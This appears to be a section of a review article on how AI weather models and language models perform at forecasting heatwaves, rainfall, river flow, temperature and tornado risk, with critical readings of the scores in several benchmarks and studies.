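Both kinds of model lose most of their detail after about two weeks. In 2026 western Europe had its warmest summer on record, with four distinct heatwaves in France. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026*, an ECMWF article, compares weekly average temperatures with ensemble forecasts. First-week forecasts followed the observed temperatures well. Second-week forecasts correctly timed the first three heatwaves but missed the August one and a cool spell between the May and June heatwaves. Longer-range forecasts correctly favoured a warm summer but gave little indication of which weeks would be hottest.

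### WeatherNext 3 and the live rankings

Rasp and colleagues compared the operational forecasts of WeatherNext 3 and the second version of the AIFS ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. For conditions well above the ground, WeatherNext 3's average CRPS was about 10% lower in the first week of each forecast. Its advantage was larger near the ground, but part of it came from how the researchers interpolated the AIFS forecasts and chose the reference data. The test was also short, covering only six weeks of one summer.

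In a longer test covering 2024, the model's CRPS for temperature at short lead times was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at airport stations absent from the model's training data. The researchers had corrected the ensemble for altitude but not for its systematic errors at each station. A forecaster with several years of readings from a station could probably close part of the gap by correcting those errors.

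The rain results depend heavily on which observations the forecasts are scored against. At early lead times, WeatherNext 3 lowered the CRPS by up to 60% against satellite estimates, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. The gauges are a more independent test than the satellite estimates, which were among the model's training targets. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3* (2026) promises users "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts". The separate test of rain thresholds stopped at 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably, so it does not show how well the model forecasts dangerous rain.

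Google's engineers ran all these tests themselves. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* is an independent public ranking that scores AI and physics-based weather models daily on live forecasts. Gear Live's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026) confirmed from Brightband's listing that WeatherNext 3 ranked first in early September 2026. The ranking measures skill in routine forecasting, and Brightband tests extreme weather separately.

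A second live ranking, the *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026), scores forecasts of daily high and low temperatures, maximum wind and rainfall in 24 cities, one to seven days ahead. It compares all models on the same cases, so leaving out difficult days can't raise a model's score. The nine entrants are physics-based models, AI weather models, the forecasts of Norway's weather service and a blended forecast from VIDRAFT, which runs the ranking.

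None of the nine is a language model, and accounts of Operational WeatherBench mention only weather models. One reason is that the older benchmarks score whole global maps. On GraphCast's grid, a ten-day forecast of even one variable has about 40 million values, far too many for a language model to write out as digits. But the 24-city ranking needs only 24 × 4 × 7 = 672 numbers a day, which a current language model could easily produce. Such an entry would be useful because it would allow a language model's own forecasts to be compared with a weather service's on dates that no training data could contain.

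Combining AI and physics-based forecasts may work better than using either alone. The US weather agency NOAA runs an ensemble that merges the two, and in initial tests it consistently outperformed the separate AI and physics-based ensembles, according to Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. This suggests that the physics-based models contain information the AI models have not learned.

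### Record heat, cold and wind

Average scores barely reflect how well a model forecasts the rarest weather, which often does the most damage. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of such weather. They used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind at each land grid point in each calendar month. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond these extremes counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

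The researchers compared HRES with three AI weather models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and Fuxi, which was developed by a team in Shanghai. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather had larger temperature errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

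The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak, as if a soft limit held them near the old extremes. A hard limit at the old heat record would make a forecast 1 °C too low when the weather broke the record by 1 °C, and 5 °C too low when it broke it by 5 °C. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records. The AI models also forecast too few records in total, while HRES forecast about the right number.

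Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the AI models essentially interpolate between weather patterns in their training data, while physics-based models use equations of motion and heat that also hold for temperatures nobody has yet measured. Blurring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A forecast that averages the possible outcomes will rarely predict a record, but blurring increases with lead time, and the gap was widest at short lead times.

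Scoring only the days when a record occurred leaves out false alarms, as does scoring only heavy rain. The researchers therefore ran two more tests. They looked at cases where the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the old record, and they compared how many false alarms each model gave for the same share of records correctly forecast. HRES did better in both tests.

The study first scored HRES against its own initial states and the AI models against ERA5, the dataset that defined the records, which could have affected the comparison. It then used HRES's initial states as the truth for every model, with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. HRES still had the lower errors, even though that version of GraphCast had been fine-tuned on data for 2016 to 2021, which include both test years.

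There are far fewer independent events than broken records, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points. Two years is also a short period for judging rare events, though the pattern was similar across seasons and climate zones.

The comparison leaves out AIFS, GenCast and both recent WeatherNext models. All three AI models in the study produce a single forecast, and a researcher quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) calls them an "older generation". An AI ensemble could include a few runs with record heat even when its average stays below the record. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and co-author Engelke are now testing such models and suspect that they have similar limits. Until those results appear, the study is strong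 evidence about the AI weather models of 2022 and 2023 but only a reason for caution about those of 2026. The study also does not cover record rainfall, because ERA5's rain data have large regional errors.

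## Tests on rainfall and river flow

Rain is harder to forecast from its own past than temperature. At the invented station, a warm day made the next few days more likely to be warm, so even a one-line formula had some skill. A rain gauge records mostly zeros and a few large values, and each day's rainfall is only weakly related to the next day's. River flow is between the two in difficulty, because soil, snow and groundwater store water and release it slowly. Few researchers have tested language models on rainfall or river flow, and most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024.

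### Zeros, rare large values and short memory

RainfallBench is a benchmark for forecasting rain over the next few hours. Its first version used the 15-minute data mentioned earlier with the heavy-rain scores. For a later version, described in *How Effective Are Time-Series Models for Precipitation Nowcasting?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected six years of hourly data from 140 stations, 20 on each continent. At their example station, 82% of the values are zero, so even a useless forecast that never predicts rain would be exactly right 82% of the time.

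The amount of rain varies enormously from one wet hour to another, so a few cloudbursts can dominate a squared-error score. The last hour's rain helps somewhat to predict the next hour's, but readings from earlier in the day add little, a pattern the researchers call temporal decay.

The first version's results show how fast errors grow. The networks received six hours of data and forecast the next one or three hours. The table gives errors in the data's rainfall units, averaged over all forecast steps.

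| Network | MSE, 1 hour | MAE, 1 hour | MSE, 3 hours | MAE, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-sLSTM | 0.0083 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| DLinear (linear model) | 0.0099 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Informer (transformer) | 0.0093 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| iTransformer | 0.0411 | 0.175 | 0.088 | 0.203 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.0429 | 0.182 | 0.089 | 0.208 |

P-sLSTM, a network that reads the series step by step and emphasises recent values, had the lowest errors of these five, but its MSE was almost five times as large over three hours as over one. DLinear's errors were only slightly higher, although it is just a linear model. PatchTST's one-hour RMSE (0.21) and MAE (0.18) are unusually close, which is possible only if the error has nearly the same size at every step. PatchTST probably forecast a little rain all the time, unless a fault in the rescaling added a constant.

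The ranking is different in the later version. Averaged over the stations, PatchTST has the second-lowest MAE of the 17 networks. Informer has the lowest MSE when combined with an extra module that the researchers designed for dry spells and recent values. Such rankings seem to depend heavily on the data and the error measure. No network in either version contains a language model, so RainfallBench shows how difficult rain is to forecast but does not test how well GPT or Claude would forecast it.

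### GPT-4o on rainfall in 15 US cities

In *Exploring large language models for climate forecasting*, Wang and Karimi (2025) tested GPT-4o on rainfall in 15 US cities with very different climates, from Phoenix and Reno to Mobile and the wet town of Forks, Washington. All the forecasts started from 30 September 2023. A short test covered daily rain from 1 to 15 October, and a long test covered monthly rain from October 2023 to September 2024.

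For comparison, Wang and Karimi trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that retains information from earlier in a series as it processes later values. They trained it on daily records from 1900 to 2022 and call it the "expert model". To make a forecast, it used the previous 60 days of rainfall and high and low temperatures in the short test, and the previous 60 months in the long test.

In every prompt, they asked GPT-4o to act as a climate prediction system, to consider only information from before 30 September, and to reply only with numbers. The four conditions differed in what else the prompt included. The table gives the average RMSE across cities in the short test, and the correlation between the forecasts and the 30-year average in the long test.

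| Forecaster | Information supplied | RMSE, 15 days | Correlation with 30-year average, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, condition 1 | City and dates only | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, condition 2 | The LSTM's rainfall forecast | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, condition 3 | The LSTM's temperature forecast | Similar to conditions 1 and 2 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, condition 4 | Three climate indices | Long test only | 0.62 |
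| LSTM | 60 days or months of local records | 0.06 | 0.59 |

Giving GPT-4o the LSTM's forecast hardly helped in the short test. In the long test, it raised GPT-4o's RMSE and lowered the correlation between its forecasts and the actual rainfall. The temperature forecasts and the climate indices also made the monthly forecasts worse.

The LSTM forecast 0.5 to 0.6 for Atlanta on 11 and 12 October, and rain did increase on those days. GPT-4o received this forecast in condition 2 and lowered the peak to between 0.1 and 0.2, about the 30-year average. It did the same to peaks in Pensacola, New York and Dallas. It also flattened two peaks that the LSTM had wrongly forecast, in Phoenix and Tucson. Its tendency to flatten peaks was strongest in wet cities such as Mobile and Baton Rouge.

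Wang and Karimi do not state a unit for rainfall, but it is almost certainly inches, because the average of 0.1 to 0.2 a day would be far too low for Atlanta in millimetres. Converted from inches, GPT-4o's errors were about 5 to 6 mm and the LSTM's about 1.5 mm.

### How much the rainfall study supports

In condition 1, the prompt gave GPT-4o only the name of a city and a range of dates, although it ended by asking the model to use "the supplied data". A meteorologist given only this information would also answer with the historical average, so the correlation of 0.86 mainly shows that GPT-4o had learned the climate of US cities well. The correlation is not evidence that the model misinterprets recent measurements, because the prompt included none.

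GPT-4o's short-term errors are also about as large as those from always forecasting the average. Suppose a city gets 0.55 inches of rain on each of two days and none on the other 13. A constant forecast of 0.15 inches has an RMSE of 0.20 inches. Smooth forecasts score well on RMSE when the timing of rain is uncertain, as the earlier example of a single storm showed.

GPT-4o may have had reason to doubt the LSTM when it flattened the Atlanta peak. The peak was 11 and 12 days ahead, and the prompt described the LSTM's output as a "potential" forecast to combine with the model's own knowledge. In an additional long-range test, Wang and Karimi supplied the standard deviation of past rainfall for each month as a measure of the LSTM's uncertainty. GPT-4o then followed the LSTM closely, and its errors fell nearly to the LSTM's level. The researchers had hoped it would lean more towards the average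 in the more variable months, but it did not. How closely GPT-4o keeps to the average therefore depends at least partly on the wording of the prompt.

The LSTM's RMSE of 0.06 inches is very hard to believe. Over 15 days, a city with that RMSE cannot have a daily error above 0.23 inches, or 6 mm. The dry cities lower the average, but even if the LSTM had made no errors in the five driest, the other ten would still average 0.09 inches, and a city with that RMSE cannot have a daily error above 0.35 inches. Even weather models lose most of their detail after about two weeks. On 30 September, Atlanta's own temperature and rainfall records can have contained almost no information about the city's weather on 11 October. A network trained to minimise squared error on such data should forecast something close to the average every day, rather than a peak on the right dates.

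The published article does not explain the LSTM's low error. It has the same design and numbers as the preprint that Wang and Karimi posted in November 2024, and its text gives neither errors for individual cities nor any check of the LSTM on other dates. In the conclusion, they say they used the LSTM "assuming it could generate reliable future predictions". The low error may come from luck, a fault in the calculation, or information about October 2023 that somehow reached the LSTM. Until somebody repeats the test, the gap between 0.20 and 0.06 is poor evidence of how far GPT-4o lags behind a trained network.

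The tests also provide little evidence because they use only one start date. The short test has 225 daily values, but Mobile, Pensacola and Baton Rouge are close enough to share the same storms, and the researchers report no repeated runs. The long test covers one year for each city.

In Condition 4, Wang and Karimi gave GPT-4o the actual values of the three indices for October 2023 to September 2024, which no forecaster could have had at the time. The indices describe sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific, a slower pattern in the North Pacific, and air pressure over the North Atlantic. This information should have helped GPT-4o, but its forecasts got worse. This suggests that the model could not use a list of index values to predict local rainfall.

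Wang and Karimi's study doesn't include a physics-based model either, although its discussion once calls the LSTM "the physical model". They suggest that GPT-4o predicts averages partly because it lacks physical constraints, but the LSTM lacks them too. A weather service's forecast from 30 September 2023 would have been a more informative comparison. Xu and colleagues conclude that no language-model agent matches AI weather models in numerical prediction.

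Two of the study's findings do not depend on the LSTM's accuracy. When given no data, GPT-4o produced rainfall forecasts that resembled the historical average, and under one prompt it moved another model's peaks towards that average.

### Rain one to four weeks ahead

GPT-4o can also answer by writing and running computer code. In *On the Opportunities of (Re)-Exploring Atmospheric Science by Foundation Models*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave it a file of data for southern China and its surroundings. The file contained the rainfall of 1 May 2024 and 18 other quantities, such as wind, temperature and humidity at three heights. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the average rainfall in each of the next four weeks.

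GPT-4o wrote a program that did the following:

1. It fitted a linear regression that estimated the rain at each grid point on 1 May from the 18 other quantities at the same point and time.
2. For each future week, it filled all 18 quantities with random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. It put these numbers into the regression and saved the result as the forecast.

The regression describes where it rained on one day, not how weather changes. The random numbers are not possible weather, since the temperatures in the file were presumably in kelvin and values between 0 and 1 would mean air close to absolute zero. According to the program's comments, a real application would use actual data, but GPT-4o still returned the file as the requested forecast.

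The researchers attribute this to a failure to understand the task. The task was also close to impossible, because one day of data from a region contains little information about its weather four weeks later. A good answer would have been the long-term average for May, with a warning that the file contained too little information for a better forecast. GPT-4o had answered with the average in the test on 15 cities, but its answer here was much worse than the average.

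In another test from the same study, the researchers gave GPT-4o the monthly sea temperature of the Niño 3.4 region, in the tropical Pacific, for 1981 to 2022. It fitted an ARIMA model with no seasonal term and forecast between 25.5 and 25.6 °C for every month of 2023. The actual temperatures moved far from this range after February. The forecast was flat because of the ARIMA model GPT-4o had chosen, so a smooth forecast from a language model does not always reflect how the language model itself continues numbers.

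These are single examples from mid-2024, when GPT-4o was new. They show mistakes that such a model can make, but not how often it makes them.

### A benchmark for river flow, soil, snow and oxygen

River forecasters have a stronger trained baseline than Wang and Karimi's LSTM. Hydrologists traditionally use process-based models, which calculate how rain and melting snow pass through the ground into a river. *AIFL* (2026), which presents an LSTM for daily river flow worldwide, cites evidence that LSTMs outperform even process-based models that specialists have calibrated for a region. LSTMs learn best when trained on many river basins together.

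Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From RNNs to Transformers*, compared an LSTM with 11 other networks that they class as transformers, and with the linear model DLinear. Their main score is the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²].

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and observations, α is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and β is the same ratio for the means. A perfect forecast scores 1. A constant forecast of the true average has an α of zero, and scores about −0.41 if its correlation is also counted as zero. Unlike RMSE, the KGE penalises forecasts that vary too little.

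In the first task, the networks estimated each day's value from the past year's weather and fixed features of the place, such as slope and soil. They were not given earlier values of the quantity they were estimating. Liu and colleagues left two of the 11 transformers out of this task because they trained too slowly. The table gives the median KGE.

| Quantity | Places | LSTM | Best other network |
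|---|---|---|---|
| River flow, United States | 531 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| River flow, worldwide | 3,434 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Soil moisture, worldwide | 1,317 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Water stored in snow, western US | 525 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Dissolved oxygen in rivers, US | 236 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The LSTM was clearly better on river flow, and about equal to the best transformer on the other three quantities.

In two further tasks, the networks forecast river flow in the 531 US basins, using past flow and the weather of the forecast period in one task and only past flow in the other.

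| Days ahead | Flow and weather: LSTM | Flow and weather: best other | Flow only: LSTM | Flow only: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.10 |

At seven days ahead, including weather data improved forecasts far more than any choice of network. The weather came from records, so a real forecast, which depends on predicted rain, would score lower than the left half of the table. The right half is the fairer comparison for a language model given only past flows, and every network there did poorly beyond the first day. This result also adds to the doubts about the rainfall study, because river flow depends on its past values for longer than rainfall does, yet an LSTM given only past flows had little skill a week ahead.

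### Language models continuing a river's record

Liu and colleagues then gave five language models 90 days of past flow from a river basin and asked them to forecast the next 7, 30 or 60 days. They chose seven of the US basins at random, partly to limit the cost, and made forecasts over one year. The prompt included the basin's area, latitude and longitude, but its template has no field for the date, rainfall or temperature, so the models had little basis for predicting whether the spring snowmelt was about to begin.

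The researchers also tested models trained only on time series, including TimeGPT and Tiny Time Mixers, as well as an LSTM they trained on the same seven basins. The table combines scores from the article's supplement. The last column gives the error in the volume of the highest 2% of flows.

| Forecaster | KGE, 7 days | NSE, 7 days | NSE, 30 days | NSE, 60 days | High flows, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
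| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.84 | −10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.13 | −0.48 | −16% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.15 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.17 | −21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.50 | −23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −1.19 | −36% |
| LSTM (trained) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −39% |
| TimeGPT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −27% |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −30% |

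Liu and colleagues call the results "surprisingly promising" because GPT-3.5 and one of the Llama models had a higher seven-day KGE than the LSTM. (The article names Llama 3 8B, but according to the supplement, the Llama score of 0.54 belongs to the 70B version.) However, the LSTM had a much higher Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency than every language model, and GPT-3.5 was no better on this measure than a constant forecast of the average flow.

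The formulas explain most of the disagreement. A persistence forecast repeats the latest flow. If that flow has a correlation ρ with the flow some days later, the forecast has a KGE of ρ and an NSE of 2ρ − 1. The study includes no persistence forecast, but with ρ at 0.5 one would have a KGE of 0.5 and an NSE of 0, very close to GPT-3.5's scores. An LSTM trained on squared errors instead shrinks its forecasts towards the average when the flow is hard to predict. This improves its NSE but lowers its KGE, and causes it to underestimate high flows by 39%.

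The language models' river forecasts were therefore less flattened than the LSTM's, the opposite of the result for rain in the 15 cities. A likely reason is that GPT-4o was given the name of a city and could draw on information about its climate from training data, while the models in the river test were given a list of recent numbers to continue. At 60 days, the river forecasts would have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to the average. GPT-3.5's mean squared error was 84% higher than that of a constant forecast of the average flow.

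Seven basins are too few for firm conclusions, and they may be unusually easy. The LSTM scored a KGE of 0.50 on them at seven days, compared with 0.15 on all 531 basins when it received only past flow. Liu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on the tasks that include weather data and report very low or negative scores, so the model could not accurately predict river flow from weather data in a prompt.

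The test of pretrained models required 90 days of measured flow, which an ungauged river does not have, so it does not support the suggestion that these models could help in basins without gauges. The trained networks are more useful in such basins. When Liu and colleagues tested them on basins left out of training, using only weather and fixed features of the basin, the LSTM had a KGE of 0.62 and the best transformer 0.63.

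### Newer models on flood events

Developers have since released successors to all five language models in the river test. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) reports results for much newer models, but on a different task, in which the model carries out a flood-forecasting workflow and selects a set of parameters along the way. These scores measure the whole workflow, so they cannot be compared with scores for continuing a list of flows.

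The researchers ran 13 language models on the same 14 flood events. GPT-5.4 reached a median KGE of 0.79, just ahead of DeepSeek-v3.2 at 0.78. In September 2026 they added eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. The newer models were not better as a group, which suggests that the workflow affects the score more than the language model does.

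Repeated runs differed more than the average scores did. In ten runs per event, GPT-5.4 chose the same parameters every time for seven of the 14 events, while four other models each did so for at most three. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the centre of the forecast range for the flood peak typically varied between runs by 47% of the observed peak. Such a difference between runs on the same data would be a serious problem for an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate.

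## Tests on temperature and severe storms

Temperature should be easier than rain to forecast from past values alone. Language models have attempted temperature questions in two public benchmarks. In a third test, on tornadoes, the language models receive the output of a physics-based model instead of a list of measurements.

### Warmer or colder than today

The ForecastBench benchmark releases about 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, drawn from prediction markets and data series. One group is about whether the daily average temperature at a weather station in France or its overseas territories will be higher on a given later date than on the date of the forecast. Murphy, whose search-based forecaster was discussed earlier under leakage, used 40 of these questions, 20 from 26 October 2025 and 20 from 9 November. The later dates were 7, 30 and 90 days ahead, which gave 119 outcomes to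 score.

Murphy's system relies on a language model for the other ForecastBench questions but bypasses it for temperature, where a short formula makes the forecast. One question concerned Mont-de-Marsan in south-western France, where the average temperature on 26 October was 11.7 °C. To estimate the chance that 25 November would be warmer, the formula takes every day in the station's record that lies within 10 days of 25 November, in any earlier year. If there are n such days and k of them were warmer than 11.7 °C, the forecast probability is

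p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the probability from being exactly 0 or 1. The window covers 21 days a year and the record spans about 14 years with some gaps, so n is typically about 270. The table applies the formula to the three dates for Mont-de-Marsan. The threshold and outcomes are real, but the counts are invented.

| Date | Warmer days out of 270 (invented) | Forecast probability | Warmer than 11.7 °C? | Brier score |
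|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 150 | 0.56 | Yes | 0.198 |
| 25 November | 70 | 0.26 | No | 0.068 |
| 24 January | 35 | 0.13 | No | 0.018 |

The average Brier score is 0.095, or 69 on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

Over all 119 real outcomes, the formula scored 59.1. Cassi, a rival system that uses language models and web search, scored 51.0, barely above the 50.0 of a constant 50% forecast. Converted back to Brier scores, these are 0.167, 0.240 and 0.25, so the formula removed 33% of the constant forecast's error and Cassi removed 4%. (The score of Murphy's complete system on these questions was 60.8, presumably because it adjusts its probabilities once more at the end.)

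The formula expresses climatology as a probability. It uses the current temperature only as the threshold and ignores whether the past week was unusually warm, which loses little accuracy at these lead times. At the invented station, the correlation between today's departure from normal and the departure a week later would be only 0.12. Murphy also tried adding readings from neighbouring stations, which hardly improved the score, and thinks the method mainly lacks a weather forecast for the 7-day questions. The other two thirds of the outcomes were 30 or 90 days ahead, when even weather models have lost most of their detail, so it would be hard for any method to do much better than climatology.

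### What the temperature questions say about language models

Murphy writes that the language model struggled with seasonal data such as temperature, and that the formula did better than giving the model the series directly. The size of the difference is unknown because the results table has scores only for the formula, the constant 50% forecast and Cassi, not for a language model given the series.

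Cassi's score is only indirect evidence, because Cassi may have been answering a slightly different question. The question text gave the temperature from ten days earlier, 14.4 °C, instead of the 26 October value of 11.7 °C, which Murphy's program looked up. With a threshold of 14.4 °C, the count for 2 November might have been 70 instead of 150, and the forecast probability 0.26 instead of 0.56. Since 2 November was warmer than 26 October, the Brier score would have been 0.55 instead of 0.20. Murphy does not report which value Cassi used. Forecasts were also due on 26 October, before anyone could know the full day's average, while Murphy made the formula's forecasts months later with the complete value.

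Murphy chose the formula after trying several simple models, apparently on the same 40 questions, which may have raised the formula's score a little. The questions are also far from independent. The stations' temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, much of it from their shared yearly cycle, but the outcomes were also similar, with 19 of the 20 October questions and 16 of the 20 November questions resolving "yes". This count appears to use one outcome per question. With two starting dates and three lead times, the test covers roughly six weather situations in mainland France.

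The result is still a useful baseline. Anyone testing a language model on such questions can calculate the same frequencies in a few lines of code, and a model that can run code could do so itself.

### Temperatures in degrees: MTBench

MTBench, a benchmark from March 2025, pairs time series with related text in finance and weather. In its weather tasks, models predict temperatures rather than probabilities. *TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for GPT-5.4, several older models and its own agent, also called TimeClaw, which appears to run on GPT-5.4. The table shows the MAE and the RMSE, calculated here as the square root of the paper's MSE, both presumably in degrees Celsius. The last two columns show how often each model correctly classified the past and future temperature trends.

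| Forecaster | RMSE / MAE, 7-day task | RMSE / MAE, 14-day task | Past trend correct | Future trend correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.19 / 3.11 | 6.36 / 4.49 | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| Gemini | 4.93 / 3.67 | 5.43 / 4.03 | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek | 5.42 / 4.04 | 10.06 / 6.61 | 56.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 4.76 / 3.63 | 4.98 / 3.85 | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3 | 4.52 / 3.54 | 5.95 / 4.67 | 47.3% | 19.7% |
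| GPT-5.4 | 3.77 / 2.77 | 4.58 / 3.47 | 98.0% | 52.1% |
| TimeClaw | 3.27 / 2.44 | 3.68 / 2.74 | 99.4% | 52.5% |

An MAE can never be larger than the corresponding RMSE, so some errors in published scores are easy to spot. For instance, an MSE of 4.11 with an MAE of 3.5 is impossible, because the square root of 4.11 is 2.03. Every row here passes this check. The large difference between DeepSeek's two error scores on the 14-day task suggests that a few of its forecasts were very bad.

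GPT-5.4 had lower errors than any of the older models on both tasks. Its RMSE was 10% below GPT-4o's on the 7-day task. On the 14-day task, it was 28% below GPT-4o's but only 8% below Qwen-3's. MTBench scores the minimum and maximum temperatures separately. GPT-5.4 was better than the older models on the minimum, but Llama-3 had lower errors on the maximum.

Judging by the trend scores, newer models have become much better at reading a temperature series, but this has helped them much less in predicting which way it will go. GPT-5.4 described the trend in the numbers it was given almost perfectly, while GPT-4o was wrong a third of the time. Yet GPT-5.4 predicted the future trend correctly in only 52.1% of cases, hardly more than the older Gemini model.

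There are several reasons not to read too much into the improvement in degrees:

- The older models' weather errors all have two decimals and GPT-5.4's have three. Liu and colleagues may therefore have taken the older scores from an earlier publication, where the test conditions could have been different.
- GPT-5.4's stated knowledge cutoff is August 2025, according to Murphy's list of models. That is five months after the benchmark appeared, so the model may have seen the temperatures during training.
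- The comparison has no persistence forecast and no climatology. A reader cannot tell whether an RMSE of 3.77 °C is better than repeating yesterday's temperatures.

These errors also cannot be compared with those of a weather service. The 2.74 °C error given earlier for ECMWF's physics-based model is for one region and only the fifth day of the forecast. Liu and colleagues describe their forecast horizons as 7 and 14 days, but they report a single error for each task, not one for each day ahead.

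### How TimeClaw lowered the error

TimeClaw adds tools and written notes to a language model without changing the model's weights. It first works through practice tasks for which the correct answers are available:

1. The agent solves each task in at least two different ways, using tools such as forecasting programs.
2. It compares the errors of the solutions.
3. It turns the comparison into notes, such as rules about which tool to prefer in which situation.
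4. In the actual test, the program puts the relevant notes into the prompt, and the agent no longer sees any correct answers.

During practice, an agent tends to settle on a few familiar tools before it has tried the others, so the program randomly hides tools it has used often. A tool stays visible with probability [(1 + m)/(1 + u)]^α, where u is the number of times the agent has used it, m is that number for the least-used tool, and α sets how strongly repeated use lowers the probability. With α at 1, if the least-used tool has been used once, a tool with 19 uses stays visible 10% of the time.

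On the 7-day temperature task, the MSE was 14.2 for GPT-5.4 alone, 13.1 for the agent with tools but no notes, and 10.7 for the complete system. Most of the gain therefore came from the notes. On the 14-day task, Liu and colleagues removed only the higher-level notes and kept the routines for using tools. The RMSE was 4.58 for GPT-5.4, 3.97 for this reduced version and 3.75 for the complete system, so here the tools and their routines account for most of the gain. (The main results imply 3.68 for the complete system, a small discrepancy that the article does not explain.)

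The practice tasks use different samples from the test, but information could still leak indirectly between neighbouring stations or overlapping dates, as described earlier. The notes and tools made the agent's temperature forecasts more accurate, but its future-trend score, which measures how well it predicts the direction of change, rose only from 52.1% to 52.5%.

### Tornado risk from a physics-based forecast

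Chen (2025), in *AgentCaster*, tested language models on drawing maps of tornado risk for the contiguous United States, a task that human forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center perform every day. The language models received hourly forecasts of wind, moisture and instability from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model with a 3 km grid that the US weather agency NOAA runs. They had to work out from these forecasts where tornadoes were likely, so the test measures how well they interpret a physics-based forecast, not how well they forecast the weather from past measurements.

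The test covered the 40 days from 1 March to 9 April 2025. For each day, a model could request any of 3,625 maps (145 types for each of 25 hours) and up to 50 soundings, which are diagrams of temperature, moisture and wind at different heights above one place. It then drew areas where it forecast that the chance of a tornado within 25 miles was at least 2%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 60%. Each forecast covered the 24 hours starting 12 hours after the HRRR run began. All the language models had knowledge cutoffs before the test period.

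Because tornadoes are small and rare, Chen scored the maps against a smoothed estimate of risk rather than the exact places tornadoes struck. Chen spread each tornado report over the surrounding area using a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 120 km. Adding up the curves within 40 km of a point gives an expected number of tornadoes λ, and the "true" risk there is P = 1 − e^(−λ). Where a single tornado struck, λ is about 0.054 and the risk is 5.3%.

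For each risk level, the daily score divides the area shared by the forecast and true areas by the total area they cover together. If two areas of equal size overlap by half, the result is one third. On a day without risk, a forecaster gets 100% for an empty map and zero for any other. The overall score, TornadoBench, is an average of the daily scores, weighted by each day's highest true risk in percent, or by 1 on days without risk.

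### Results against human forecasters

AgentCaster used the Storm Prediction Center's first official outlook for each day as the human forecast, which makes it the only one of the three tests with an operational forecast for the same place and period. The table shows the human forecasters and seven of the twelve language-model versions. A false alarm is a day on which a forecaster drew a risk area although the true risk was zero everywhere. The false-alarm counts were calculated from the published rates.

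| Forecaster | Days with a valid map | TornadoBench | False-alarm days | Average distance error | Highest risk too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm Prediction Center | 40 | 18.31% | 11 | 182 km | 40.0% of days |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39 | 8.51% | 15 | 358 km | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 6.79% | 16 | 405 km | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 5.63% | 16 | 361 km | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 4.26% | 13 | 494 km | 62.5% |
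| Grok 4 | 39 | 3.85% | 21 | 450 km | 89.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 30 | 3.54% | 15 | 449 km | 83.3% |
| o3 | 40 | 3.27% | 22 | 478 km | 82.5% |

The human forecasters scored more than twice as high as the best language model and placed the centre of the risk about twice as accurately. Their score of 18.31% looks low mainly because the measure is strict. An area with the right shape and location earns nothing for a given risk level if the forecaster assigned it a different one.

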